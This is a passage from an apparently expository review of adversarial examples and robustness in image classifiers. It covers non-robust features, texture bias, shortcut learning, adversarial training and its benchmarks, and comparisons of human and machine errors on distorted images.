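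The gain was limited, however, and it shrinks under stronger attacks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this experiment with ε at 8, robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that the cleaning failed to remove from the images.

### Objections to the relabelling experiment

A small change to a picture can carry a faint trace of visible features. Pushing a picture towards "plane" may make it slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. When the labels are random, a network can learn from even a faint trace. Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage*, using ten provably robust features. A linear classifier restricted to these features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test photographs after training on the random-target set, but only 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on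 the shifted set.

Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the shifted version, but that the result for random targets calls for more caution. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the concern was valid and was one of their main reasons for making the shifted version. The 43.7% accuracy from the shifted version is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% from random targets.

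Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, found a similar result without altering any images. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, collected the 18,768 training photographs that it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these photographs reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a classifier for handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so that a dress might become an "8". A network trained on these labelled pictures classified 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace argues that a trained model's mistakes contain information about what it has learned, so the new network partly copies the old one.

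The original team replied that copying helps only if the copied features work on real photographs. Suppose a half-trained network calls a horse on grass a frog because many frog pictures have green backgrounds. A second network trained on that mistake learns to associate green with frogs, which helps on the test set. This seems right, but Wallace's experiment still limits what the accuracy figures can prove. People can see a green background, so the fact that a network can learn from wrong labels does not show that the features it learns are invisible to people. The conclusion that they are invisible depends on the small size of the changes and on the shifted labels.

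The most important objection is that some adversarial examples contain no useful features and only exploit accidental faults, or "bugs", in a single network. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed such examples by attacking one network while requiring ten others of the same design to keep giving the right answer. With ε at 8, 98.6% of his attacks fooled the network they were made for, but only 0.8% had the intended effect on a newly trained one, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. A network trained on a shifted set made from his examples scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs, so the changes had taught it nothing useful.

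Nakkiran also built a task in which the data have no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. The task is to distinguish almost black images from almost white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and some wrong labels. A simple classifier can solve it and withstand very large changes to the images. After a ResNet-18 fitted nearly all of 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels, changes about a ninetieth of that size flipped its answer on almost every test image. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust. This agrees with the mathematical result that fitting noisy labels requires steep slopes.

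Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had claimed fixing the bugs will not make adversarial examples disappear, not that all adversarial examples come from useful features or that the data set alone causes them. Nakkiran's results are compatible with that claim, but his replication raises doubts about how much non-robust features contribute. With the standard attack at ε = 8, his new network gave the correct label to 23.7% of test photographs and the shifted label to 40.4%, so it had learned more from the visible content. In the original experiment, the network gave the correct label to 43.7% and the shifted label to 16.2%. The relative weight of the two kinds of feature evidently depends on the attack and the training.

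Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common the bugs are. They trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting points and counted an adversarial example as a bug if the adversarial change did not also alter the average output of those four. Weak attacks on CIFAR-10 often produced bugs, while most successful examples from stronger attacks used features the networks shared.

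Standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time under the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts used in training, whereas about 86% of deliberately non-transferable ones returned to the correct label. However, attacks could also transfer because networks of the same design share a fault unrelated to useful features. In the toy experiments on superposition, 98% of attacks transferred between networks that had arranged their features in nearly the same way.

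Non-robust features may explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks of different designs. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on a shifted set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that had learned most from this set. Nakkiran's adversarial examples fit the same pattern, since they did not transfer and taught a new network almost nothing.

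Researchers also disagree about whether these patterns should be called features. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh constructed a feature that counts as non-robust under the formal definition only because it mixes a robust, useful signal with a fragile, useless one. The original team agreed that the definition allows this, but replied that an attack would reverse only the useless part, so training on the shifted set would have failed if the features were of this kind. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues found that non-robust features lose most of their usefulness for networks trained without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. They regard the features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. Their finding limits how general the features are, but it does not show that ordinary classifiers, which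 learn from labels, ignore these features.

None of these experiments explains why people do not use the same patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, suggests that human vision may not be sharp enough to detect them, or that people may be unable to take in fine patterns spread across a whole image. It also notes that people can guess the labels machines give to many adversarial images at rates well above chance, so people may pick up some of the same patterns.

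### Texture and shape

Classifiers can also differ from people in how they use features that both can detect. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard design in 2018, apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They were commonly thought to recognise objects by building up increasingly complex representations of shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using *cue-conflict images* made with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another.

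One test image combined the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 classified it as "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, followed by "indri" (a lemur) at 26.4% and "black swan" at 9.6%. All other categories, including every kind of cat, shared the remaining 0.1% or so. The same network had labelled a picture of elephant skin alone "Indian elephant" with 81.4% confidence. The study found that networks trained on ImageNet strongly favour texture, unlike people.

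When the researchers trained the same network design on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of the photographs altered by style transfer, it learned to use shape instead of texture. Only the training images changed, so this is direct evidence that the preference depends on the data. A network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs can use texture without penalty, because an animal's skin and its outline nearly always indicate the same label.

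However, a cue-conflict image shows only which cue a network favours. A network that uses both cues but relies slightly more on texture will follow texture on every conflict image and appear to ignore shape, although it might classify most objects correctly from shape alone. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time and compared the effects on people and networks. They concluded that CNNs depend mainly on *local* shape, which would include the outline of an ear or a paw but not of the whole animal. Modern training methods and newer designs, including vision transformers, reduced this dependence substantially. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

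Suppression has its own drawback. A photograph without texture is unlike anything in the training set, so accuracy may fall because the network needed the texture or because the whole image is unfamiliar. Still, the 2025 results make it hard to argue that texture bias is a general property of CNNs, and the 2018 scores come from an older generation of networks. The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because a network that recognises small pieces of outline without checking how they fit together could classify a conflict image by its elephant skin and still lose accuracy when those pieces disappear.

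### Backgrounds and other shortcuts

Relying on textures or backgrounds is an example of what Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They argue that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this problem. They note related problems in comparative psychology, education and linguistics, and suggest that shortcuts may be common to biological and artificial learners. If so, people and machines both take shortcuts but differ in which ones they take.

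A background can outweigh an animal's shape in a classifier's decision. Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. Suppose also that the network can so far tell the animals apart by shape 90% of the time, and that its mistakes about shape are unrelated to the ground. Grass then makes "cow" 19 times as likely as "camel", while a cow-like shape makes it 9 times as likely. The classifier minimises its loss by multiplying these odds. For a cow on grass, they are 171 to 1 in favour of "cow", but for a cow on a beach they are 19 to 9 in favour of "camel", so the classifier answers "camel" with 68% confidence.

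This classifier gets every cow on a beach wrong, but an ordinary test would not reveal the problem because the classifier scores 95% on new photographs from the same source. If further training raises its accuracy on shape to 98%, a cow-like shape becomes evidence for a cow at odds of 49 to 1. The classifier then gets 98% of beach cows right, although its confidence in those answers is only 72%. Learning to use shape therefore corrects the error only once shape is more reliable than the background.

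Real networks have many more cues, and they do not learn all of them equally fast. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes evidence that they favour the cues that are easiest to learn. When researchers added noise designed to minimise training error to the training images, networks learned the noise and performed terribly on clean images. The same work reports that networks may give different answers for the same object in different surroundings, which fits the drop in accuracy that Beery and colleagues found at new camera locations. Neither observation shows how much of a given error on a natural photograph is due to the background, because lighting, distance and camera angle usually change with the background.

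### Unusual poses, hard photographs and meaningless patterns

Changing only an object's orientation avoids some of that confusion. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) reported that strange poses of familiar objects easily fool neural networks. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a white-box attack in which the attacker may rotate or move an object in three-dimensional space by any amount. Software renders the object in each pose, and the attacker uses the network's weights to search for poses that the network misclassifies.

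These failures need a different explanation from those caused by small pixel changes, where thousands of tiny changes add up in the most harmful direction. An attacker who can change only a rigid object's pose controls just six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. A more likely cause is that the training photographs show most objects from a few usual angles. The test does not directly show that people would do better, since they can also find it hard to recognise an object from an odd angle.

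*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes ObjectNet as a set of real photographs collected from crowd workers, with controlled backgrounds, object rotations and camera viewpoints. These controls weaken the usual association between an object and its surroundings. Because several conditions differ from ImageNet at once, a lower overall score on such a set is not enough to tell which one is responsible.

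ImageNet-A, the collection of unaltered photographs on which DenseNet-121 scored about 2%, gives even less direct evidence about why classifiers fail, because Hendrycks and colleagues selected pictures that a classifier had got wrong. When they tested possible remedies, altering the training images in the usual ways hardly helped, and adding other public training data helped only a little. Better network designs led to more substantial gains, which suggests that these errors were partly a limitation of the networks of 2019.

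The same researchers built a second collection, ImageNet-O, to test whether classifiers can detect images outside their training distribution. DenseNet-121 did little better than chance. Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated a more severe form of this problem in 2014 with meaningless patterns. They produced the patterns by artificial evolution and by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes an image to raise the score of one category.

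Both methods succeeded, which suggests that the high confidence was not peculiar to the evolutionary method. The experiments on patterns and on ImageNet-O both tested older classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. Their confidence figures do not apply to a vision-language model that can answer "this is only a pattern", because its task is different.

### Non-robust features in ordinary photographs

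The relabelling experiments showed that classifiers can learn from non-robust features, but in most accounts these features help on unaltered images and do harm only under attack. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Jammers* that they also cause mistakes on unaltered images. The researchers compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The standard network alone was right on 10.0% of them, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 4.3% (2,140 photographs).

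To test whether fine detail was misleading the standard network on those 2,140 photographs, the team filtered it out, leaving them slightly blurred. The network then classified 31.8% of them correctly. The same filter reduced its accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so blurring did not make images easier in general. When the team transplanted the fine detail of a misclassified photograph onto another picture, the network gave the same wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases. The detail therefore misled the network almost only in combination with the rest of its own photograph, unlike a pattern that fools a classifier wherever it is placed.

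Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the group, but nearly as many new ones entered it. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as non-robustness moving from one image to another. A simpler explanation may be that many of the photographs were near-ties that almost any small change would tip. Because they were chosen for the standard network's errors, its accuracy on them can only rise when the images change. Two standard networks would also each be right on some photographs where the other fails, so only disagreement beyond that level can count as evidence that non-robust features caused the errors.

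## Experiments in training classifiers to resist small changes

Ordinary training lets a classifier use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that a tiny change to the image can reverse. *Adversarial training* penalizes reliance on such patterns by attacking the network throughout its training. The best results on the standard tests come from this method, but even the most robust network on record misclassifies about a quarter of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 when ε is 8.

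### Training against the worst allowed change

Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The aim is to find the weights θ that achieve

minimum over θ of E[ maximum over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where J is the loss, x an image, y its label, and δ a change that moves no pixel value by more than ε. E stands for the average over the training data. The inner maximum is an attacker who picks the most damaging allowed change for each image. The outer minimum is a trainer who picks the weights that do best against that attacker.

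For a linear classifier, the inner problem of finding the most damaging small change can be solved with simple arithmetic. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack reverses the weak features, so any weight on them counts against the correct label. The strong feature contributes 0.90 toward the correct label on average and would still contribute 0.82 after the same shift of 0.08, so training against the attack leaves weight only on the strong feature.

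A deep network has no such formula, so the attacker has to search. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a training round that starts by adding a small random change to each image in a batch. The program then applies the fast gradient sign method with a step of 2 and trims any total change above 8 back to 8. It does this ten times, a procedure known as *projected gradient descent*, and then adjusts the weights to lower a loss that covers both the altered and the original images.

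The search makes training take much more computation. An ordinary round takes about as much computation as running the network three times on each image. With ten attack steps, a round takes about as much as 27 runs, or nine times the ordinary amount.

Training with a one-step attack instead of a ten-step attack would save most of this computation. But a network can lower its loss against a one-step attack without becoming robust, because the loss can come to curve so sharply around each image that a single step no longer finds a damaging change. Attacks with more steps then succeed almost every time. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a strong method that needs little computation collapsed in about half its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs avoided collapse and reached about 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Catastrophic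 Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), two of four training methods had a robust accuracy of 0.00% at ε = 12, though they still classified 80% and 62% of unaltered images correctly.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

A defence can stop an attack from working without making the network robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually does not alter its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack cannot use it to choose how to change the image.

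The adversarial examples still exist. With ε at 8, an attacker can push about half of all pixel values across a rounding boundary, which changes each of those rounded values by 32. To choose which values to push, she can compute the gradient as if the rounding step were absent, reuse adversarial examples made for another network, or try many changes and watch the output. Researchers call an attack designed around a particular defence an *adaptive attack*. Many published defences had never been tested against a competent one.

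In 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) explains that one of the four, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so hiding the gradient is unlikely to inflate the score.

AutoAttack lowered many published accuracy figures. In late 2020, the leaderboard on RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed the network of Madry and colleagues at 44.04% on CIFAR-10 with ε at 8. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, a 2020 conference paper, scored 0.26%, and *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, from 2019, scored 0.28%. A network with no defence scored 0.00%. The choice of attack also affects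 the measured accuracy of defences that work. One network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* scored 51.31% against projected gradient descent with 50 steps and 42.43% against AutoAttack.

An AutoAttack score is only an upper limit on a model's accuracy under attack, because a stronger attack may find errors that its four attacks miss. RobustBench therefore restricts the kinds of model it accepts and invites adaptive attacks on them. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) assembled rival sets of attacks and tested them on 13 defences that they had not used to choose the attacks. When the change to each pixel was limited, their best set matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13. The gain was small, because AutoAttack already scored 98% or more on their measure of how close an attack comes to the best result from all their attacks. Nobody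 knows how close that best result is to the true worst case.

Their objection to testing at a single ε matters more in practice, because one defence may do better than another at the standard ε but worse at a larger one. When Scionis and colleagues varied the size of the change on ImageNet, all ten defences moved at least two places in the ranking.

### What more data and larger networks can achieve

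Mathematical results had suggested that robust classifiers need far more data and parameters than ordinary ones. Bartoldson and colleagues tested how far both would help on CIFAR-10 with ε at 8, where the best robust accuracy was about 71% and ordinary classifiers scored nearly 100% on unaltered images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so they used image generators to make up to 100 million more of each of several qualities. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on these images and fitted the results with a formula of the form

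L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the loss on a test that mixes altered and unaltered images, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants, with adjustments for the quality of the generated images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, so E is the loss that no amount of scale removes.

According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters, less than a third as many, reached 71.59% on the same budget. The study's largest network, trained on 500 million samples, set a record of 73.71%, with 93.68% on unaltered images.

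The formula also predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their record network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

The estimate of 10³⁰ therefore extends a fitted curve hundreds of millions of times beyond the largest run, so a small error in the exponents would change it enormously. The curve also describes only one family of networks trained with one method. It shows that simply scaling up that method is hopeless, but not how much a better method could achieve.

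### Altered images that people also misread

A ceiling of 90% could reflect a flaw in the method or in the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 of 10,000 altered images that their best network misclassified. Three people labelled each image and marked their confidence as high or low, then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4 was a fourth rater for the altered images.

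Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set was 90.46%. Their accuracy on the 2,629 images they did label was about 64%. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four raters, or one with high confidence, gave the original label. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people agreed on a wrong category. The rest did not clearly show anything.

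These images do not meet the condition that people's answers stay the same. But the study was small, and all three people were on the research team. Nobody checked the assumption that people would get the other 7,371 images right, so 90.46% is closer to an upper limit than a measurement.

The attack also does not account for all the human errors. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals. Whether that means 25 percentage points or a quarter of their original accuracy, they must also have misread between 11% and 15% of the originals, which are blurry pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. So a third or more of their errors on the altered images might have occurred without the attack. The measured drop may also be slightly too large, because the raters saw the originals second and could have remembered the altered versions.

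Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Nobody should expect a score of 100% on a test that includes invalid images, but the gap between the network and people is 17 points with or without them, so they do not explain why the network does worse.

People also had the easier task, because the attacker chose the changes to fool the network and people then saw the resulting images. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that a search aimed at people might have lowered the human score further. Attacking a network with different weaknesses would also have produced different altered images and perhaps a different human score, so the match between the predicted ceiling and the human 90% could be a coincidence.

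### The best results so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench and found none newer than 2024. One method, MeanSparse, holds the record on each data set below. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

| Data set | ε | Best robust accuracy | Same network on unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
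| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 44.78% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

ImageNet results have improved quickly. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) claimed a record of 38.61%, and *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 47.60%. The allowed change on ImageNet is half as large as on CIFAR-10, so progress on the two datasets is not directly comparable.

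Robust networks were still less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. This fits the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their simplified data, but it does not show that the trade-off is unavoidable for photographs. One robust ImageNet network was 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

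Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, started from networks that others had trained adversarially. At many points inside each network, they replaced any value close to its usual average with the average itself. They reasoned that small deviations carry little information about the image but can be exploited by an attacker. On CIFAR-10, this raised the score of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 75.28%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

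The extra 1.57 points may overstate the improvement. Replacing a range of values with a constant makes the gradient zero across that range, much as rounding does, and this can weaken the three of AutoAttack's four attacks that follow gradients. Amini and colleagues also ran their own adaptive attack, but on a ResNet-18, which is much smaller than the record-holding network. The original 73.71% does not depend on this step.

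More recent defences have not clearly beaten these records. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) reports 94.16% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 67.53% under an adaptive attack that its own authors ran. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) presents a method for cleaning each image before a classifier sees it, and claims results roughly level with the best methods that use no extra data. Such defences are difficult to test because the attacker needs a gradient through both the cleaning step and the classifier. According to the review *Auto-ART* (2026), the DiffHammer framework evaluates defences that clean images with diffusion models, a type of image generator.

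Many papers from 2026 use smaller networks to test methods that need less computation. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, describes an add-on that raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under a combination of attacks by about 5 percentage points. Such work could make robust training practical with less computation, even if it doesn't raise the highest reported accuracy under attack.

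### Patches, viewpoints and weather

Adversarial training protects against the changes the attacker was allowed to make during training, but many ordinary changes are far outside that set. If a camera shifts by one pixel, a value at the edge of a black object on a white wall can change by 255. A patch can change a small area of the picture by any amount. If a patch covers 1% of a photograph and changes the values there by 128, the total change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, is about three times the largest possible when each value can change by at most 4 (ε = 4).

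Training could still help with such changes if it taught the network better features in general, but the available tests are discouraging. *Auto-ART* describes MultiRobustBench, a test of 16 models against 9 kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy across the attacks was below random guessing. Worst-case accuracy is a severe standard, because it counts the most damaging attack against each model, and a strong enough attack defeats any classifier. Still, the result shows that a model that scores well against one kind of change may do badly against another.

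Changes in weather and viewpoint need separate tests. The toolkit described in *EasyRobust* (2025) uses AutoAttack for adversarial changes and separate image collections for blur, simulated weather, sketches and objects in unusual settings. Bunzel warns that results on corrupted images or unfamiliar data may differ from AutoAttack scores. A robust accuracy of 62% on ImageNet therefore does not establish how well the network would classify a road sign in fog or with a patch stuck to it.

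### Features that robust networks share with people

Ilyas and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks rely much less on non-robust features. The images in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues offer some evidence that these networks rely instead on features people use. For about 280 of the 2,629 images, the attack led the network and most of the raters to the same wrong category, so the changes must have altered something both relied on. Earlier experiments found that images made with robustly trained networks fool people more easily than images made with ordinary networks.

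Some of that agreement would arise anyway, since a blurry cat looks like a dog to almost any observer. People also often disagreed with the network. Of the images that fooled it, 1,902 (72%) still counted as valid, and people labelled about 83% of those correctly. Most successful attacks on what was then the most robust network therefore left the right answer visible to people. Amini and colleagues believe that non-robust features persist after adversarial training but have less influence, and the gain from MeanSparse fits that view if it holds under stronger attacks.

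## People and machines tested on the same distorted images

Bartoldson and colleagues compared people with a network on images that an attack had altered to fool the network. A fairer comparison shows both the same images with distortions that were not designed to fool either, such as noise, blur or low contrast. In 2018 people clearly did better on such tests. The best networks now recognise at least as many distorted images as people do, but they still tend to get different images wrong than people do.

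### A forced choice after a glance

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, used a task that later studies have mostly kept. A person sees an image and then has to click on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog or chair, even if they are unsure. Random guessing is right 6.25% of the time. With only 16 categories, people don't have to learn ImageNet's 1,000, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog.

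The networks still produced a probability for every ImageNet category. The researchers added up the probabilities that belonged to each everyday category and took the highest total as the network's answer. This method favors everyday categories that contain many ImageNet categories. If a network spread its probability evenly over the 1,000 ImageNet categories, "dog" would get more than 10%, while an everyday category with only one ImageNet entry would get 0.1%. Later studies average the probabilities instead, which removes this advantage.

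Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise meant to limit feedback in the brain from later stages of visual processing to earlier ones. The networks in the study have no feedback connections and process an image in a single forward pass. The test therefore compares the networks with people recognising images at a glance.

The study collected 82,880 answers in twelve experiments. Each experiment tested a different distortion, and most had five or six participants. The three networks, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, had been trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Colour changes affected people and networks about equally. People did slightly better than the networks at low contrast, and much better on images that were rotated, blurred, warped or covered in noise.

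As the images got worse, the networks also began to favour a few answers. Under heavy noise, ResNet-152 called almost everything a bottle. People kept spreading their answers roughly evenly over the 16 categories.

The researchers then trained new networks on distorted images. These networks did better than people on the exact distortions they had trained on, but generalised very poorly to others. For example, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people. People had never practised on many of these distortions either, so at least part of their robustness must come from something more general than having seen the same distortion before.

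### Whether two observers fail on the same images

Accuracy counts errors without showing where they fall. Two observers who each get 80% of the images right may share all of their errors or none of them. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced *error consistency* to tell these cases apart. The calculation starts from the observed agreement c_obs, the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. It then subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, chance agreement is

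c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and error consistency, written κ (kappa), is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose two observers are each right on 80 of 100 images. If their errors are unrelated, we expect both to be right on 64 images and both to be wrong on 4, so they agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. Both are then wrong on 8 images, twice the number expected by chance, and each is wrong on 12 others that the other observer gets right. κ would be 1 if they were wrong on the same 20 images, and −0.25 if they had no errors in common.

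The measure ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it a truck, they count as agreeing. A difference in accuracy also limits how high κ can go. If one observer is right on 95% of images and another on 80%, κ cannot exceed 0.35, because the first makes too few errors to match all of the second's.

The 2020 study applied the measure to sixteen standard networks and to people's answers from earlier experiments. One set contained 1,280 cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture point to different categories. On these images, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and a ResNet-50. It was slightly higher, at 0.080, between a person and AlexNet, a network from 2012.

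Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that its developers had presented as the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. Its κ was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, so feedback of this kind evidently did not make its errors more like people's. However, the people in this experiment saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, which makes it a poor test of the benefits of feedback.

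Different networks agreed with one another more than people did. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 reached an agreement of 0.793, although one has 121 layers and the other 18. People may have agreed less partly because they get tired and sometimes click on the wrong icon, whereas a trained network normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same image. The level of agreement between people is therefore a more sensible target for a model than a perfect score of 1.

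Low error consistency is evidence that two observers work differently, but high consistency does not prove they work alike. Geirhos and colleagues compare the second case to two sorting programs that use different methods but always produce the same list.

### Larger training sets closed the gap in accuracy

The 2018 study showed different images to different people, so researchers could not use its data to compare errors image by image. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They assembled 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes and many kinds of noise and blur, and compared these answers with those of 52 models.

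The best models now matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets. The amount of training data mattered more than the design of the network. A vision transformer trained on 14 million images, about ten times as many as ImageNet contains, was more accurate than people on average. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images, was more accurate than people by a large margin. Networks trained mostly without labels did about as well as those trained with them.

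Adversarial training had the opposite effect. Across five ResNet-50s with increasing amounts of it, the networks with more adversarial training made more errors on images with random degradations. Rotating an image by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 50%. This agrees with the evidence that robustness to one kind of change often does not carry over to another.

More accurate models made errors more like people's on only some of the sets. On twelve of the 17, where the models' accuracy exceeded people's, the more robust models had no higher error consistency with people than the others. On the remaining five (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), people were still more robust, and error consistency was strongly correlated with model accuracy. On sketches, some models agreed more with people than with standard networks. Part of this correlation may be arithmetic,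 because a model far less accurate than people cannot have high error consistency with them.

CLIP, trained on 400 million web images with their text, came closest to people across all the measures. Its large training set can't be the whole reason, since Noisy Student had nearly as much data and scored poorly on error consistency. Better labels do not seem to explain it either. When the researchers had CLIP relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, the network was no more robust than one trained on the original labels. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's own method also did badly on distorted images, so CLIP's result seems to depend on combining that method with a transformer.

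Geirhos and colleagues suspected that standard networks resemble one another because they learn the same shortcuts from the same photographs. They first compared two designs trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, on five sets of images, and the κ between them ranged from 0.56 to 0.74. They then compared two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture no longer indicates the category. This κ was lower on every set. It was 0.09 on stylised images and 0.10 on line drawings, but still 0.67 on silhouettes. For these networks, training data usually affected errors more than design did.

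### New distortions for models trained on the web

Large training sets make such tests harder to interpret. A distortion tests how well a model generalises only if the model has not trained on it, and the web is full of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the older tests have lost much of their value for this reason. The best known, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet photographs. The researchers easily found pictures with similar defects in LAION-400M, a large public collection of web images.

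The researchers therefore designed six artificial distortions that should be very rare on the web, each at five strengths, and applied them to 273 ImageNet photographs in each of 16 categories. This gave 131,040 images. They tested 58 models, and 19 students gave 11,400 answers. The students saw each image for 2.5 seconds instead of 200 milliseconds and then had two seconds to choose, so the results don't depend on a brief glimpse.

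The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. The model column shows the highest score any model achieved on each distortion, so it combines results from several models.

| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it in short, bent vertical strokes | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
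| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and separates the colours | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | Covers it with 100 to 1,200 pieces of other photographs | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The best single model, a large transformer called EVA-G, scored 67.5% overall, compared with 55.2% for the best people and 47.0% for the average person. A ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the 55.2% combines the best results of several people, which makes it a demanding standard.

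EVA-G's whole lead over the best people comes from the last three distortions in the table, where it averaged 77.2% and they averaged 46.5%. On the first three, the best people led by 64.0% to 57.7%, and at the strongest level of vertical lines people did better than every model. It is fair to say that the best models match or beat people overall, but a different selection of distortions would have changed the result.

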